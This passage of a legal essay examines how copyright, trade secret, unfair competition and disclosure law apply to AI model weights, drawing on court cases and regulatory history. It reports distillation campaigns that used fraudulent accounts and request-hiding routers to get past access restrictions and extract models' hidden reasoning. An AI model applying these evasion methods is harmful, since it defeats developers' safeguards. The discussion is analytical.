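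The courts disagree partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could show that a model reproduced particular songs, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its training pictures. A British court shown a memorised photograph might not follow the Getty ruling, but the judges also seem to differ about whether weights that can recreate a work are a copy of it.

These cases make it hard for developers to defend themselves against authors while also claiming to own the weights. Arguing that weights are only statistical facts helps the defence but undermines the ownership claim, because copyright does not protect facts. A developer could support ownership by arguing that weights preserve the creative selection of the training data, but that comes closer to admitting that the weights contain other people's works. American law also denies copyright to any part of a new work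 that uses someone else's material unlawfully.

In theory, a developer could exploit memorisation by writing an essay and training its model to recite it. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, anyone who copied the weights would then also copy the essay, which has a human author. Similarly, an Apple programmer hid a name in a program, and it later turned up on Franklin's disk. This method would protect only the essay, though, and a thief might be able to remove the essay from the weights with more training.

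### Why developers keep training data private

Lawsuits over training give developers a reason for secrecy that Apple did not have. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion, and a judge upheld the amount in July 2026. According to Chambers, plaintiffs have since focused on where developers got their copies.

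Authors can rarely find out for themselves whether a model was trained on their work. Developers and data suppliers hold the evidence, as Kochetkov points out in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). A songwriter can ask a chatbot for a lyric and see whether the chatbot reproduces it, as GEMA did, but this test misses works that the model trained on without memorising them. A published list of training data would show the songwriter whether there was a case to bring.

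US intellectual property law imposes no general duty to record the sources of training data. But a developer with good records can show that it acquired its copies lawfully, which matters more after *Bartz*. A company that trains only on licensed works might want to publish its sources. Developers have the strongest legal reason for secrecy when their sources are doubtful, although an honest developer may also want to hide its data from competitors.

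Secrecy offers less protection once a lawsuit begins, because American plaintiffs can demand relevant documents before trial. German courts have a narrower procedure, but the Munich court ordered OpenAI to give GEMA information, according to TechnoLlama's legal blog post *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. A copyright owner with enough evidence to sue may therefore learn things about a model's training data that the developer has never made public.

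## How trade secret law covers model weights

Trade secret law does not require an author, so it avoids the main obstacle to copyright in weights. A developer has to show only that its weights are secret, that their secrecy gives them economic value, and that it took reasonable measures to protect them. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the legal blog Written Description, says that weights can "potentially" qualify. It adds that AI companies clearly treat them as secrets, since OpenAI released the weights of its open model but not those of its other ChatGPT models.

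### Secrecy, value and reasonable measures

Secrecy is the easiest element to prove. Nobody can guess a trillion numbers, and a rival who repeated the training from a different random start would end up with a different file. Building on published designs, as developers often do, does little to weaken the claim. In a Shenzhen case about a recommendation algorithm, the defendant argued that the algorithm used only public models. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, reports that the court protected the owner's particular choice and ordering of those models, which the owner had found by extensive testing.

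The weights' value has to come from secrecy, so a high training cost is not enough by itself. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of weights, explains that a competitor with the file could offer the same model at almost no extra cost. If a better model is free to download, an old model's weights may be worth nothing to a rival, and the developer could lose its trade secret without any leak.

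The third element depends on what the developer does. Passwords, limits on which employees can copy the file and confidentiality agreements all help, and the law does not demand perfect security. China's Supreme People's Court accepted similar measures on 25 December 2025, in a case that 吴 and 郑 describe. The owner, which made a product that recognises where a reader's finger is pointing, claimed its training code and nearly a million labelled images as secrets. It had protected them with staff agreements and access controls in GitLab, a system for storing code.

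In one case, a company's former chief technology officer founded a rival, which three of the company's core developers joined. In under two months, the rival was supplying technology similar to what the first company had taken 17 months to develop. The court thought this implausibly fast and required the rival to prove that it had developed the technology independently, which it could not do. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes what is apparently the same ruling and notes that the two products made the same recognition mistakes. The claim concerned code and images rather than weights, but a developer would protect weights in much the same way.

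Weights are harder to guard than a recipe for growing crystals because they have to be in constant use. According to *CloakLM*, developers serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and the same weight file stays in use for millions of requests. A developer therefore needs its cloud providers, as well as its staff, to keep the file confidential.

Staff agreements also have limits, because employees take their experience with them when they leave. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI hired its employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time, this time without letting xAI amend it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she held that asking a new employee about past work is not encouraging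 theft. AI companies are likely to keep bringing such suits, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say are attractive because of competition for engineers and the lack of other protection.

### Open release and leaks

A developer that publishes its weights ends the trade secret in them, even if it attaches a licence. In a Chinese dispute over training data, a company had collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 hours of it on its website under an open-source licence. Another company offered the 200 hours for download to attract users to its own site. The courts found that the owner had given up secrecy in those 200 hours by publishing them, but still ordered the second company to pay 100,000 yuan, plus costs, for unfair competition because it had ignored the licence (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室, *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Beijing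 government office).

A developer that releases its weights can still keep its training data and methods secret.

A leak is different because the owner did not choose it. The thief remains liable, as does anyone who uses the file knowing it was stolen. But the claim weakens as copies spread, because information that everyone can find is no longer secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted an order against one of the people who had posted a program that defeated DVD copy protection. The program had spread across the internet before the owners sued, so the court found that the secret had probably already been lost.

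The same could happen to weights that leak onto public websites, as Meta's did in 2023. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) warns that owners may lose practical control over how others use leaked models. Theft by a single competitor does less legal damage, because the file is still unknown to everyone else and a court can order the thief to stop using it.

### Selling a program and selling access

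In 1983, copyright protected Apple's object code where secrecy alone could not, because customers had to have the code on their own machines, and a rival such as Franklin could copy it from there.

A model's customers need only its answers. They send questions over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answers. The weights never leave the developer's control, so customers have no file to copy.

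| | Program sold in 1983 | Model used remotely | Model released for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gets | Object code | Answers | Weights |
| What can stay secret | Source code | Weights, data and methods | Data and methods |
| Need for copyright | High | Low | High, but protection is doubtful |

A frontier developer that sells only access to its model can do without copyright. This weakens the analogy with *Apple v. Franklin*, because such a developer would lose very little if a court ruled that copyright does not cover weights.

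### Copying a model through its answers

Secrecy leaves one large gap, because a rival can learn from the answers. The delivery-fee model had two weights, 0.9998 and 5.03. Suppose the shop keeps them on its server and a rival submits orders of 10 and 20 dollars. The rival sees only the results:

`10 → 15.028`
`20 → 25.026`

If the rival guesses that the formula is a straight line, they can calculate both weights. The results differ by 9.998 over a gap of 10 dollars, so the first weight is 9.998 ÷ 10 = 0.9998. The second is 15.028 − 9.998 = 5.03. These weights would never have been a trade secret, because anyone could readily work them out.

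Nobody can solve for a trillion weights this way. A rival can instead collect many questions and the original model's answers, then train its own model to produce similar answers, a technique called distillation. The new model has different weights but behaves like the original on the kinds of tasks the rival asked about. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

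In February 2026 two American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI complained of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from.

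In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for a programmer who uses Claude every day. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns by their patterns, such as near-identical prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would provide training material for a model that reasons step by step. Anthropic also said that within 24 hours of its releasing a new model, MiniMax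 redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

The accused companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report on OpenAI's memo appeared in The News. DeepSeek answered a similar accusation in 2025 by telling reviewers of its *Nature* paper that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though it accepted that its training text from the web could include AI-generated answers. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and other request data, sometimes with help from industry partners, but it did not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check its claim.

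The accusations have still had a political effect. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April 2026 that Google and xAI had made similar complaints. That month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation, according to ASIS International.

### Whether distillation is improper means

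Trade secret law forbids distillation only if the rival used improper means to get a secret. Anthropic accused the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, but its post did not mention trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a law firm article, reports no published decision that directly addresses the issue. Sarah Tishler, a partner at the firm, told the New York Times in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation is illegal (Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*).

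Developers can argue that the federal statute counts misrepresentation as improper means, which fits fraudulent accounts well. Distillers can argue that the statute excludes reverse engineering from improper means, and that studying a product's behaviour is one of the oldest forms of reverse engineering. The version of the firm's article on Mondaq suggests developers could respond that reverse engineering usually means taking apart something one has bought, while a distiller extracts something the owner chose not to release.

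OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal commentary, argues that someone who accepts such a term and knowingly breaks it loses the right to reverse-engineer, and that getting around access controls is improper means. But in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), where a company had reverse-engineered a trial copy of a program although its licence forbade this, a federal court in California held that breaking the licence did not turn reverse engineering into improper means. The owner could still sue for breach of contract.

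The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). Compulife kept a secret database of insurance premiums but let the public request individual quotes from it through a website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many quotes could be misappropriation even though each one was public, and sent the case back. Compulife then won on this claim, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the result in 2024.

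*Compulife* would probably help a developer prove improper means, but the developer would still have to identify the secret the rival took. Each insurance quote was a piece of Compulife's database, so enough quotes could reproduce the secret. Claude's answers are not pieces of its weight file, so a rival cannot obtain the weights by collecting them. A developer would do better to claim something it hides from customers, such as the full step-by-step reasoning behind an answer. Anthropic accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct this reasoning.

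A developer has a fairly good trade secret claim against a rival that lies about its identity to extract hidden reasoning, but a weak one against a paying customer who trains a model on ordinary answers. Even a good claim may be hard to enforce against a company in China.

Some developers may rely on technical defences instead. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) presents a proof of concept for a method that changes how likely a model is to choose each word, so that a rival learns less from its answers.

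### The Douyin ruling

A Beijing court has protected a model's weights without relying on trade secret law or copyright. On 15 June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched a filter that turned users' faces into cartoon characters as they filmed. Douyin had trained the filter's model on artists' drawings paired with real faces. On 4 August, Yiruike added a very similar filter to its app, B612.

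Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition and asked for more than 5 million yuan. The trial court awarded 1.5 million yuan for unfair competition, plus 100,000 in costs, and rejected the other claims. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025, as National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports.

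The evidence of copying came mostly from the models themselves. According to the Beijing casebook, experts found that the two models closely matched in structure, layer data and other technical settings, and the two filters' pictures had similar flaws. Yiruike said an outside developer had built its model independently, but it produced no adequate records of the work. The court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's model directly.

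The legal basis was article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and respect business ethics. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) translates the official summary. The court reasoned that Douyin's investment in training had given it a competitive interest in the model's structure and parameters. It found that Yiruike had unfairly harmed Douyin by avoiding that investment and offering a close substitute to the same users.

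Douyin did not have to show that its model was secret. That may have mattered, because filters of this kind often run on the user's phone. If Douyin's did, its customers received a copy of the model, much as Apple's customers received copies of its programs in 1983. The summary does not explain how Yiruike obtained the model.

The Supreme People's Court chose the ruling as a model case in September 2025. In April 2026, Song Yushui, the Beijing court's vice-president, said the ruling had filled a gap in the protection of core AI achievements (Cao, 2026, *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*). The casebook's commentary is more cautious, warning that unfair competition law is not a universal solution for new technology and that courts should accept reasonable similarities between models, such as those from public techniques.

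The ruling would also be hard to use against distillation. The judges relied on matches inside the two models, and a distilled model has different weights. A developer would have to persuade a court that copying a model's answers is unfair too. American law has no general clause as broad as China's, so an American developer in Douyin's position would probably have to prove a trade secret or a breach of contract.

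### Showing a secret to a regulator or auditor

Showing a trade secret to a regulator or auditor who has a duty to keep it confidential does not end its protection, because the information still meets all three elements of a trade secret. It is not generally known in the trade, it has value because competitors lack it, and sharing it only under a duty of confidence is a reasonable measure to keep it secret.

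Congress has written the *Kewanee* rule, that an owner may reveal a secret in confidence, into parts of federal law. Under the federal trade secret statute, a company does not waive protection by giving a secret to the government or a court for a prosecution under that statute. The statute also shields employees who reveal a secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected crime. These provisions do not cover safety audits, but they would make little sense if confidential disclosure to the state destroyed a secret.

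Recipients must have a duty of confidentiality before the disclosure. Capricorn lost its trade secret by depositing its code at the Copyright Office, because the people who could inspect the code had no duty to keep it confidential. It made no difference that the file belonged to a government office.

A developer that gives information to a regulator also has to consider public records requests. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act exempts commercial information at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore get that assurance in advance and mark what it hands over. If a law demanded the information and made the agency's files public, filing it would end the secrecy, and the developer would have to rely on the Constitution.

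A contract can bind an auditor as firmly as a statute binds an official. But an audit firm may also work for the developer's competitors, so the contract should cover the firm's staff and subcontractors and limit how they use the information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that evaluators need privacy too. An evaluator has reason to hide its test questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass.

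Weights are among the easier secrets to protect during an audit because the auditor rarely needs a copy. The auditor can query the model remotely, as a customer does, or run deeper tests on the developer's machines. A 2-terabyte file of weights is also hard to copy by accident. A training method or a list of data sources is more exposed, since an official could reveal it in one careless email.

Confidential access also lets someone check whether information qualifies as a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even when the information may not qualify, and that nobody can test the claim without seeing the information. An auditor with a duty of confidence could see it without ending its trade secret protection.

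## Pesticide data and trading algorithms: when regulators asked for secrets

Governments sometimes order companies to hand over their secrets, and then use or publish them. In 1984, ten months after *Apple v. Franklin*, the US Supreme Court decided when the government must pay for doing this, in a case about pesticide test results. The closest software example began in 2015, when the US regulator of futures markets asked trading firms for source code that was both copyrighted and secret.

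### Monsanto's test results

Monsanto, a chemical company, invented active ingredients for pesticides. Developing one candidate typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and a company could wait 14 to 22 years for any return. The average company tested 20,000 chemicals for each one it marketed.

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company must register a pesticide before selling it and support its application with test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over registration in 1970, could use this data in two ways that Monsanto disliked. It could rely on the data when a rival applied to register a similar product, which saved the rival from repeating the tests, and it could release the data to the public.

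Monsanto argued that both uses took its property without compensation. A trial judge agreed and barred the EPA from enforcing the relevant parts of FIFRA.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it that way, as Missouri's did. Justice Douglas had written in *Kewanee* that a trade secret is not property. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority in *Monsanto*, pointed out that an owner can transfer a secret or put it in a trust, and that a bankrupt owner's secrets pass to the trustee. The EPA argued that FIFRA overrode Missouri's property law. Blackmun answered that if Congress could do that, the Constitution's protection against takings would have no force.

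The Court still had to decide whether the EPA's actions amounted to a taking. Courts usually consider the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment. Blackmun found Monsanto's expectations decisive, and these depended on the law in force when the company submitted each set of data. Congress had rewritten FIFRA in 1972 and 1978.

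| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law told it to expect | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | FIFRA protected formulas but did not mention test data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not publish trade secrets that Monsanto had marked as such | Yes, unless the government paid |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish most health and safety data | No |

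For data from before 1972, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to reveal secrets without legal authorisation. Blackmun held that the Act did not guarantee secrecy, because Congress could later authorise disclosure. He thought a company in an industry of such public concern should have anticipated this.

Justice O'Connor dissented on this point, and her argument is hard to answer. Until 1970, the government's policy was to keep the data confidential. The majority treated the 1972 amendments as a firm promise, but they provided no penalty for disclosure unless the official intended to defraud. Under the Trade Secrets Act, officials could go to prison. She did not see why companies should expect more confidentiality under the weaker prohibition just because Congress had placed it in FIFRA.

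The data from 1972 to 1978 was different because Congress had given an explicit guarantee. Publishing a secret after that would destroy the owner's advantage over competitors, and Blackmun thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data itself.

After 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA might publish the data it submitted, but it submitted data anyway because it wanted registrations. Monsanto argued that the government was making it give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. The Court rejected this argument, reasoning that a company chooses voluntarily when it knows the conditions and accepts them in exchange for a registration, provided the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. It noted that Monsanto had expanded its research after 1978 and kept submitting data.

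The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer. Suppose a developer sends a regulator its risk assessments in 2027 under a law that guarantees confidentiality, and the legislature orders their publication in 2029. The developer would have a strong claim to compensation for any trade secrets in them. If the 2027 law had allowed publication from the start, the developer would have little basis for such a claim.

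### What the ruling left to Congress

Even a company that proves a taking does not normally get its secret back. The government owes compensation under the Fifth Amendment, but it does not have to pay in advance. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have blocked the EPA, because Monsanto could sue the United States for compensation afterwards. A federal agency can therefore publish a trade secret if a statute allows it and the agency is willing to pay.

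The trial judge had also thought that publication served no purpose, because the EPA had already checked that each pesticide was safe and the label told buyers what they needed to know. Blackmun answered that Congress decides how much the public should learn. He added that publication lets outsiders check the EPA's decisions and lets people judge risks particular to their own use of a product. For example, a regulator may approve a pesticide for ordinary conditions, but a farmer may have an unusual crop or a well near the field.

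In its 1978 amendments to the pesticide law, Congress treated evidence about a product's safety differently from instructions for making it. The amendments generally protected manufacturing processes and certain details about inert ingredients, unless disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. They also barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A similar rule for AI models might treat the results of safety tests differently from the weights and training methods.

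The 1978 scheme also gave companies benefits in return for their data. The developer of a new active ingredient got ten years in which the EPA could not use its data to support a rival's application. For other data, a rival that relied on it within 15 years had to offer compensation, and if they could not agree on a price, either could ask for binding arbitration. The deposit demand in the Valancourt case failed because the government gave no comparable benefit in return.

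### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report every ingredient they added to each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publishing it would not be an unconstitutional taking.

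The tobacco companies sued before they had handed anything over, and they had good evidence of secrecy. According to the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), only a few people inside each company knew a brand's full formula, and suppliers shipped ingredients in packages that disguised the contents. Several companies had tried to reverse-engineer their rivals' cigarettes, but they could find out only a brand's chemical composition and could not recreate it. An ordered list of ingredients would have made copying much easier, and some of the brands were worth billions of dollars.

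The companies won on 2 December 2002 by two votes to one. Judge Torruella accepted that Massachusetts had a serious interest in public health, but he thought the word "could" set too low a standard for a law that would destroy a trade secret. He also doubted that publication would help smokers much, because a dangerous additive might be buried in a long list.

Minnesota and Texas had milder laws. Minnesota required companies to report the use of certain harmful substances, such as ammonia and arsenic, and made the reports public. Texas required full ingredient lists for each brand, much as Massachusetts did, but did not allow the state to publish trade secrets. The tobacco companies complied with the Texas law and had never challenged it.

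Massachusetts relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that the companies could keep their secrets by not selling tobacco in the state. Torruella replied that Monsanto had received valuable government benefits in exchange for its data, including a registration and a period of exclusive use. Massachusetts offered only permission to go on selling a legal product. He compared this permission to the right to build on one's own land, which the Supreme Court had refused to treat as a benefit that a state could exchange for property.

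The distinction is less clear than it looks, because a pesticide registration is also permission to sell a product. If a state licensed tobacco and made disclosure a condition of the licence, the companies would be in much the same position, but the state would have a better argument.

Judge Selya, who supplied the second vote, thought Torruella had made the case too complicated. He read *Monsanto* to mean that if the companies reasonably expected their secrets to stay secret, the state would have to pay for publishing them, whatever its reasons. Torruella objected that this reading would threaten many existing laws, such as a federal statute that lets the EPA release confidential information about chemicals to prevent an unreasonable risk. Judge Lipez dissented, partly because he thought the state had promised confidentiality until it met the conditions for publishing a list.

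*Philip Morris v. Reilly* is a weaker precedent than its result suggests. The two judges in the majority agreed that the law was an unconstitutional taking, but no line of reasoning had a majority. The companies won an order against the state partly because Massachusetts had not argued on appeal that they should sue for compensation instead.

A company that submits its secrets under a law allowing publication loses most of its takings claim, as Monsanto did for data submitted after 1978. A company that objects before submitting can still argue that the state is forcing it to give up either its secrets or its market. xAI made this kind of claim against California's training data law, as *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains.

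### How an agency keeps a secret

Once a federal agency holds a company's secret, the Trade Secrets Act and the Freedom of Information Act usually govern what happens to it.

The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that the Trade Secrets Act applies to an agency's formal decisions to release information, as well as to leaks. The ruling does not let a company sue under the Act, but the company can ask a court to review the agency's decision before the documents go out. Lawyers call this a reverse freedom-of-information suit.

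The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information lets an agency withhold a record but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act forbids the agency to release such a record unless another law authorizes it. Together the two laws protect a secret fairly well, but Congress can remove the protection by statute, as it did for pesticide data in 1978.

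In 1974 a federal appeals court held that information companies were required to submit counted as confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to collect such information or would substantially harm the owner's competitive position. Other courts adopted this test, which lasted 45 years, and expert witnesses often disputed whether the harm was substantial.

The Supreme Court rejected the test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received from customers using food stamps. The department withheld the figures. After a trial, a judge found that any harm to the shops would not be substantial and ordered the figures released. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association did.

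Justice Gorsuch, writing for six justices, found no requirement of substantial harm in the statute's text. He held that the exemption applied because the owner kept the information private and had the government's assurance of privacy, and he left open whether it would apply without that assurance. Justice Breyer, joined by two others, would also have required proof of some genuine harm to the owner's commercial interests. He feared that agencies and companies could otherwise agree to keep almost anything from the public.

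The ruling makes confidential reporting safer for an AI developer, which no longer has to prove that a competitor would profit from a particular test result. Breyer's concern still matters for the public, because a safety report that embarrasses a developer may now be easier to withhold even if no competitor could use it.

The federal exemption does not apply to records held by states. In the Massachusetts case, the state's public records law protected a trade secret only if the owner had volunteered it to help develop policy and the state had promised confidentiality, so it gave little protection to a list that companies had to submit by law. California's exemption for SB 53 summaries avoids this problem.

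### Regulation AT

Some trading firms write programs that place orders on futures exchanges within fractions of a second. Under *Apple v. Franklin*, such a program is a literary work, so the firm normally has a copyright in it. The firm also treats the source code as a trade secret. Because it runs the program itself instead of selling copies, it can keep even the object code on its own machines, which makes a trading program more like a frontier model than Apple's operating system was.

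On 17 December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises these markets, published a proposal called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Many of its provisions concerned controls to stop faulty programs from disrupting a market, but lawyers paid most attention to the one about source code.

Firms covered by the rule would have had to keep a "source code repository" with a copy of all the code they used for trading, plus a record of who made each material change, when, and why. National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* explains that the repository would have fallen under the CFTC's general rule on books and records. That rule let any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect such records and required firms to produce them promptly on request, so the CFTC would not have needed a subpoena.

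Firms that trade futures have long had to keep their records open to inspection, and the CFTC treated source code like an account book. But unlike an account book, which records what a firm has already done, source code contains the strategy the firm will use in future trades.

### The objections to Regulation AT

The CFTC received 54 letters in the first round of comments on the proposal, and its *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) summarises what these and later commenters thought of the source code rule. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported the rule and called it the most important provision in the proposal. It argued that regulators need the code to investigate a disrupted market because they cannot work out a manipulative program from market data alone. Even some industry groups accepted that firms should preserve their source code. The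 Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, agreed that the CFTC should be able to obtain the code when appropriate, but objected to the required repository.

Opponents worried mainly about secrecy. Many thought that the general records rule gave too little protection to confidential code, and several wanted the CFTC to get a subpoena every time it sought code. Others feared that hackers would steal code from government servers. Some argued that the proposed rule would violate the Constitution. In remarks on the CFTC's website, one critic objected that officials could inspect the code "at any time for any reason".

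Commenters also raised practical objections. They asked whether the rule covered only the trading program or also the systems around it, and one asked whether Microsoft would have to disclose Excel's source code because a trader had built a formula in a spreadsheet. Several doubted that the CFTC had the staff to understand the code. Several also pointed out that source code alone would not explain a trading incident, because a program's behaviour depends on its market data and settings. They suggested that officials look at log files, which record what the program did.

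Many commenters called the code valuable intellectual property, but in the CFTC's account none of them based an objection on copyright. Copyright would have been a weak objection, because an official who reads source code at a firm's office makes no copy of it. If the official does take a copy, the copyright owner's only remedy against the United States is a claim for money. Copyright also would not protect the trading strategy, which firms most feared losing, because a strategy is an idea.

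### The revision and withdrawal

On 4 November 2016 the CFTC approved a revised proposal, which it published three weeks later. The CFTC said some commenters had misunderstood the original, since it had never wanted firms to routinely submit their code. Under the revision, it could see source code only with a subpoena or through a "special call", a formal request that the commissioners, not staff, would have to approve. Firms would keep their code, change records and log files for five years, but would not have to create records or logs they did not already produce.

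Under the revised proposal, staff could inspect the code at the firm's premises, read it on computers with no network connection, or move it to secure CFTC systems. The CFTC pointed to a confidentiality provision in the law governing futures markets, its own rule binding current and former employees, and the Trade Secrets Act. It also cut the number of firms covered to about 120. Some commenters had estimated that the original proposal would cover thousands.

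The vote was two to one. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted against the proposal mainly because the CFTC could still obtain source code without a subpoena, according to the futures industry's trade association (FIA, 2016). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) explains that a subpoena comes with procedural safeguards for its recipient, including the ability to challenge it. The CFTC answered that subpoenas are for investigating possible offences, while its market surveillance staff might need to look at code after an unusual event without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

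By then the dispute was narrower than the public argument suggested. The CFTC could already subpoena source code, and the firms did not dispute this. The two sides disagreed over whether officials should be able to see the code without starting a formal process that a firm could contest.

Giancarlo led the CFTC from 2017 to 2019, and it never adopted the rule. *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, dates the withdrawal to 25 June 2020. The CFTC's notice, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), appeared on 15 July and cited feedback on the proposals. The CFTC instead proposed general principles for how exchanges should manage the risks of electronic trading. *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, from the law firm Davis Polk, reports that the CFTC indicated it would not demand source code without a subpoena.

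The trading firms won without going to court, so no judge ruled on their constitutional argument. A takings claim would probably have been weak, because the CFTC did not plan to publish any code and confidential inspection does not end a secret. O'Connor had drawn a similar distinction in *Monsanto* between an agency's internal use of a secret and its release to the public. The firms won by persuading commissioners that the risk of a leak outweighed the benefit of easier access.

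Katyal describes a 2017 New York City bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used for purposes such as policing. The council also dropped this requirement after critics warned that it would expose the city's systems to security risks, and set up a task force to study the city's use of algorithms.

The CFTC's revised definition of source code in Regulation AT included the "configuration files and parameters" a firm used for trading, so it would probably have covered the weights of a machine-learning model that placed orders. The argument about log files applies more strongly to AI models, because a reader can learn even less from weights than from source code.

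### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements also limit what regulators can demand. These limits came from companies' fear that a foreign government would make them hand over source code before they could sell there and then pass it to local competitors.

The strictest well-known American limit on demands for source code is article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which came into force on 1 July 2020, six days after the CFTC dropped Regulation AT. It bars the three governments from requiring a company from another member country to give access to its software's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. An earlier clause in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed but never ratified, covered only mass-market software and did not mention algorithms.

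An exception in Article 19.16 lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, as long as there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote adds that making the code available in this way should not harm its status as a trade secret.

If a Canadian trading firm were subject to Regulation AT, a special call after a market disruption would easily fit the exception, because officials would be requesting particular code for a particular reason. The 2015 version would be harder to defend because it opened the whole repository to any official at any time, though the CFTC could answer that each visit was a specific inspection. Reviewing every product before it goes on sale would be harder still to defend. A law requiring all AI developers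 to submit their source code before release would conflict with the main rule, unless the government could bring it under one of the USMCA's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health.

The clause covers only companies from another member country, so it does not protect an American company from its own government. A company also generally cannot sue under it. It would have to persuade its government to bring a dispute against the other government.

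The United States has changed its position on these clauses more than once. In October 2023 it withdrew support for a similar rule in World Trade Organization negotiations, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic debate about regulating technology companies. In an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to require American companies to provide access to source code as a condition of doing business there.

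Rules that protect source code probably do not cover model weights. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result, and protects an algorithm only if it is expressed in source code. Programmers do not write weights as source code. A Canadian regulator would have to rely on the agreement's exception for regulators to demand an American developer's training program, but probably not to request safety test results or permission to run the model.

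## xAI's challenge to California's training data law

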